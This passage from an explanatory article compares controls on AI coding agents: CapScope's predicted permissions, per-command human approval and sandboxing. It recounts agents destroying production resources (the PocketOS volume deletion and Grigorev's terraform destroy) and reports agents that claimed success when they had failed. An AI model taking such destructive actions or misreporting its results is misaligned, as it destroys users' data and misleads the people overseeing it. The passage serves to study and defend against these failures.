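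CapScope completed only four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents and as many as the shared policy, but average time more than doubled, partly because agents kept retrying blocked calls. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction had left out a permission that the repair needed. In two others, the runner found the right fix but the patcher never received it. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time.

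The experiment used only small repairs and one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. Predicting permissions from file names is probably harder for a large migration, so the failures and delays could grow.

CapScope might well have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since a routine staging task would be unlikely to have included permission to send requests to Railway's API. It would have helped Grigorev less, because the text of `terraform destroy` is the same whichever state file is in the folder. Permission to delete the duplicates with that command would also have covered production.

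Permitted commands can also do harm indirectly. `pytest` runs the project's own code, and CapScope doesn't check what that code does. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts what any program the agent starts can reach.

### Approving each command

The more familiar control is to have a person approve each command. Nolan notes that Claude Code users can require approval for chosen actions, but some prefer to let the agent act on its own, partly to save time. Grigorev had turned off the permission checks.

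An approval step might not have saved the course platform. Grigorev saw the agent propose `terraform destroy` and let it run because the idea made sense. A useful approval request would have listed the resources the command would delete. Grigorev now has the agent generate a plan, then reviews the plan and runs the command by hand.

The PocketOS request would also have been hard to judge in full, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention production. Still, a request to delete a volume during a routine task should have made a developer suspicious.

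Bouras and colleagues switched off human approval in their experiment, so no measurements compare it with CapScope. In principle, each covers a weakness of the other. A person can reject an action that is of a permitted kind but makes no sense in the circumstances, which CapScope can't do. But people who approve many calls read them less carefully, as Huang and colleagues warn, while software applies the same check to every call.

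The two also work together. CapScope can ask the user for approval only when a call falls outside the agent's permissions, so the user would see fewer requests. The model can't approve its own request. Approval might have allowed the two repairs that failed for lack of a permission to succeed, and a refusal could have ended some of the retries.

### Permitted calls with wrong values

None of these controls reliably catches a call that is allowed but contains a wrong value. For example, an agent with permission to create calendar events may enter 60 as the duration of an hour-long event when the service measures duration in seconds. The credentials are correct, and the number would look reasonable in an approval dialog.

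A capability could in principle test such values, because its test applies to all of a call's arguments. For example, a company could restrict an email tool to addresses in its own domain. But someone has to know in advance which values are acceptable, and the rule, like documentation, goes stale when the interface changes.

Delays and backups help only if someone discovers the mistake in time. In the calendar experiment by Xu, Yin and colleagues, agents with outdated experience nearly always reported success when they had failed, so users had little reason to check. Railway keeps daily backups for six days. If an agent fills a field with wrong values and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily backup will contain the error. Only an older weekly or monthly backup, if the customer scheduled one, might still have the correct data.
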